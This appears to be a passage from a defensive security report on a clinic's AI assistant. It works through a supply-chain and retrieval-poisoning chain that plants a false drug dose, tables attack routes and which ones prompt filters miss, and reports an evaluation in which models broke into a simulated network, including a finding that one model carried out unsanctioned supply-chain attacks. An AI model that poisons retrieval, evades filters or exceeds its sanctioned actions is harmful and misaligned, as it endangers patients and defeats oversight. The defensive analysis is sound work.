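The usual protection is a second site. If each of two sites is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for only about 53 minutes a year. Sites in the same city aren't independent, since they may share a power grid and a flood or a war can hit both. The clinic can easily keep a second copy of its open-weight model, though a spare GPU is more expensive. It should also copy its document index, which nobody else could replace.

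The backup site needs the same protection as the main site. If the clinic normally uses a TEE but its backup server has none, an attacker who controls the backup can read patients' questions just by forcing the main site offline.

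## How the routes combine and which defences cover them

One attack on the clinic can make another possible. A compromised package can expose the key to the document store, and an attacker with that key can change what the assistant tells nurses about their patients.

### From a bad package to a wrong dose

Suppose the clinic's application installs a new version of a small PDF-reading library in which someone has hidden malicious code. The code copies the keys on the server, including one for updating the application's retrieval index. A few days later, the attacker uses that key to add a passage that looks like one of the clinic's protocols but gives a dangerously high dose of the blood thinner. When a nurse asks about a patient with weak kidneys, the assistant cites the passage, and the patient receives an overdose.

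Four defences would have different evidence to work with at each step:

| Defence | The package copies the key | The attacker writes to the index | The nurse gets the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Nothing, because there is no prompt | Nothing, because the text goes straight to the document store | An ordinary question and, if the filter also checks retrieved text, a plausible protocol |
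| Output filter | Nothing | Nothing | A normal answer with a citation, unless the filter compares doses with a separate drug database |
| Access log | Perhaps a connection to an unfamiliar address | A write with a valid key, perhaps at an odd hour | Which passage the assistant used, and for which question |
| Provenance check | A missing build record, if the attacker bypassed the official pipeline | A passage that no pharmacist has approved | The same missing approval, if the application checks again before using the passage |

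The access log helps only if somebody reads it, and even then the write may look normal if the malicious code sends it from the clinic's own server. But after an attack, the clinic can use the log to work out which patients to call.

The provenance check can stop the attack before anyone gets hurt, as long as the stolen key can't also write approvals. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose package checks stop 50% of these attacks, the approval check stops 80% of the rest, and the dose check stops 30% of what remains. The share that reaches a nurse is

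0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 7%

If the key can also write approvals, the approval check stops nothing:

0.5 × 1 × 0.7 = 35%

A simpler fix is to give the program that answers questions a key that can only read the index, and to update the index from a separate machine. The bad package could then copy the clinic's documents but not change them.

Criminals have often completed the first step, as in the LiteLLM campaign, and PoisonedRAG showed in experiments that planted passages can change answers. There is no well-known case of criminals using a compromised package to change a medical answer. One reason may be that a thief can sell a stolen key the same day, while changing a dose earns money only through extortion and otherwise appeals only to someone who wants to hurt somebody.

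An attacker could also combine traffic analysis with poisoning. Someone who watches the clinic's Wi-Fi could learn which subjects the nurses ask about and plant documents on those subjects.

### Which attacks can text filters detect?

In the last column of this table, "researchers" means that researchers have demonstrated the attack and criminal use isn't publicly known.

| Route | Access needed | At risk | Can prompt-level defences detect it? | Control that acts on the cause | Who has used it |
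|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A leaked or copied key | Money, data, sometimes weights | No, if the requests are ordinary | Narrow, short-lived permissions | Criminals, routinely |
| Malicious package or tool | A way to publish software that the victim installs | Every secret on the machine | Rarely | Pinned versions, delayed upgrades | Criminals, repeatedly |
| Model file that runs code | An upload that the victim downloads | The server that loads it | No | Safetensors | Unknown uploaders of real malicious files |
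| Poisoned training data | Web pages or fine-tuning data | The model's behaviour | Depends on the effect | Control over data sources | Researchers |
| Planted document | Write access to a source that the system reads | Accuracy, private data | Partly | Limits on who can write to the index | Researchers |
| Planted memory | A link or page that the user opens | Later answers | Partly | User approval of each note | Ordinary businesses |
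| Traffic analysis | A view of the encrypted packets | Topics, sometimes text | No | Padding and grouping | Researchers |
| Cache timing | An account on the same service | Whether someone sent a given text | No | Separate caches | Researchers |
| Spying through a shared processor | A program on the same machine | Prompts and answers | No | Separate machines | Researchers |
| Rowhammer | A program on the same GPU | Weights, sometimes the whole machine | Depends on the effect | An unshared GPU, less vulnerable memory | Researchers |
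| Electromagnetic emissions | Days beside the device | Weights of small models | No | Shielding, locked rooms | Researchers |
| Interposer | Physical access to the server | Everything the protected machine handles | No | Control over who can touch the server | Researchers |

Stolen keys and traffic analysis clearly bypass prompt-level defences, because a thief's requests can be harmless and an eavesdropper sends none. Filters can limit what a thief does with a key, as in the Storm-2139 case, but they don't prevent the theft.

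Cache timing is a less obvious case because the attacker sends guesses as prompts. Each guess is harmless text, so a filter that checks prompts one at a time has no basis for blocking it. Counting similar guesses from the same user might expose the attack, but that monitors the user's behaviour rather than the content of a prompt.

The claim is only partly true of poisoned retrieval, because a filter may catch a hidden instruction but will usually miss a false dose. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant memories deliver their instruction as a prompt, so an input filter has a fair chance of catching it.

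Whether an output check catches altered weights depends on what the alteration does. If the model starts writing gibberish, almost any check will detect it. If the attacker has removed the model's refusals, a separate output filter can still block harmful answers because it doesn't rely on the altered weights. But if the model gives the wrong dose of one drug and is otherwise normal, a general filter will let the answer through. The filter should also run on a different machine from the model, since an attacker who takes over the model's host could otherwise turn the filter off.

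### What the incident figures leave out

General figures on data breaches support the conclusion from the table that packages and keys are the everyday problem. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which covers all kinds of computer systems, reports that outside suppliers played a part in 48% of breaches and that intruders got in through software flaws in 31%. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* gives 13% for abused credentials, but this counts only how intruders first got in. Someone who enters through a flaw and then copies every key on the server is counted under flaws.

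ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that supply-chain compromises were the most common cause of AI security incidents, at 30%, in IBM's annual survey of organisations that have had a breach. That category includes apps, programming interfaces and plug-ins, so it is broader than malicious packages. Of the organisations with an incident involving AI they had approved, 29% reported a loss of data integrity, which could mean a planted document or many other things.

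Some figures on AI incidents concern "shadow AI", the tools employees use without their employer's approval, which is a different problem from attacks on deployed systems. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* reports that incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. For example, a nurse could paste a patient's record into a personal chatbot account without anyone attacking the clinic's assistant.

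Government counts have their own bias, towards attacks that are publicly visible. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, collected mainly from open sources, according to Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). Just over half were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it stop responding. These are easy to count because anyone can see that a site is down and hacktivists like to boast about them, but they often do little damage. WAM's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns* (2025) reports that only 2% of the hacktivist incidents in ENISA's previous count disrupted a service.

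Eavesdropping is at the other extreme. If victims notice and report a share p of attacks, the chance of seeing no reports after N attacks is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If victims report one attack in 100, there is still a 5% chance of seeing no reports after about 300 attacks. If they report half, the chance is below 5% after five attacks. Owners would notice widespread GPU crashes, so the lack of known criminal cases is fairly good evidence that criminals aren't causing them with Rowhammer, but it is very weak evidence that they aren't using traffic analysis.

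Better reporting rules would help only with attacks that victims notice. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes a planned British law that would require essential services, including health care, to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

### How AI changes the cost of an attack

On December 1, 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the network had strong security controls and that its builders hadn't planted a way in. The models started without any login and had to gain administrator control of the company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded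 in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never gained administrator control of those systems.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 per run, the $10,000 budget of RAND's level 2 attacker would pay for 59 runs. RAND set its levels in 2024, and a small team with a good model can probably now do work that needed a larger team then.

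In several ways, the test was easier than a real break-in. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Although all 12 runs succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

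A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This makes the result weaker evidence about an attacker who starts from outside. But a malicious package also starts inside the victim's network, so the accidental starting point is fairly realistic for the clinic's bad PDF library.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thinks it's possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

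The safeguards on public models should hold back many attackers for now, but an attacker can run an open-weight model without those safeguards. Haigh expects open models to reach similar hacking skill during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best models by four to six months. That date is uncertain, because when AISI measured the gap earlier in 2026, it warned that the result didn't predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability.

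AI probably helps attackers most with attacks that need skill and an internet connection, such as finding exposed keys, writing malicious packages and composing believable documents. Some of these attacks may not need a human attacker. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model could also help write the software for a Rowhammer attack or for analysing packets. It can't easily get someone onto the clinic's Wi-Fi or fit an interposer in a locked server room, so AI should help less with those steps.

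Attacks that use AI seem to be increasing quickly. ENISA found that AI often had only a supporting role in 2025, according to Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*, but ITPro reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. These attacks use AI against any kind of target, so they don't show how often anyone attacks an AI system.

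### Where the clinic should start

Defending keys and packages should come first. Criminals already use both routes, the attacks are cheap, and a successful one can lead to almost everything else in the table. The clinic can begin by listing every key on its servers and removing any permission that the application doesn't need.

Haigh advises fixing flaws within hours, which is another reason to let urgent security fixes skip the three-day wait for new packages. He also advises treating any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

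Securing write access to the retrieval index should come next, even though criminals aren't known to have used this route against a clinic. An attacker could write a believable paragraph with almost no effort, and it could injure a patient more directly than most of the other attacks could.

Several defences against the laboratory attacks are cheap enough to be worth having. The clinic can separate the caches on its server, pad its answers and turn on ECC, which slows down even GPUThor. Rowhammer would rarely be the best option for someone who can already run code on the server, because they could copy the server's keys in seconds. The clinic can put off shielding the server against electromagnetic probes.

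Other organisations would rank these threats differently. A laboratory with valuable weights has to worry more about insiders, and a messaging company that promises to keep messages secret from its own staff has to worry about interposers. Traffic analysis may be the most serious threat for a dissident whose government runs the network.

### What the law and official guidance cover

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 15*, also lists AI-specific problems that developers must address "where appropriate": poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

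These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which could include the clinic's assistant if regulators treat it as a medical device.

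Article 15 fits some of the routes better than others. It describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, so a document planted for retrieval would have to count as an input designed to cause a mistake. Rowhammer alters a model's outputs, so it should fall under the general duty, but the article's description of model poisoning covers components used in training, not weights changed in memory later. Traffic analysis doesn't alter anything, though it might count as a confidentiality attack, a term the article doesn't define. Using a stolen key for ordinary work such as translation is also hard to classify, because the system still works as its developers intended.

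The main American guidance on this subject is voluntary. NSA (2025) announced it on May 22, 2025 as advice on securing the data that organisations use to train and operate AI. The FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists the guidance's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it learned from.

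Poisoned training data and planted documents fit well under those headings, but LLMjacking and attacks that use packet sizes, cache timing or flipped bits in the weights have no obvious place there. A clinic that used only Article 15's list and those three headings as its checklist could vet every document in its index and still send unpadded answers over its Wi-Fi.
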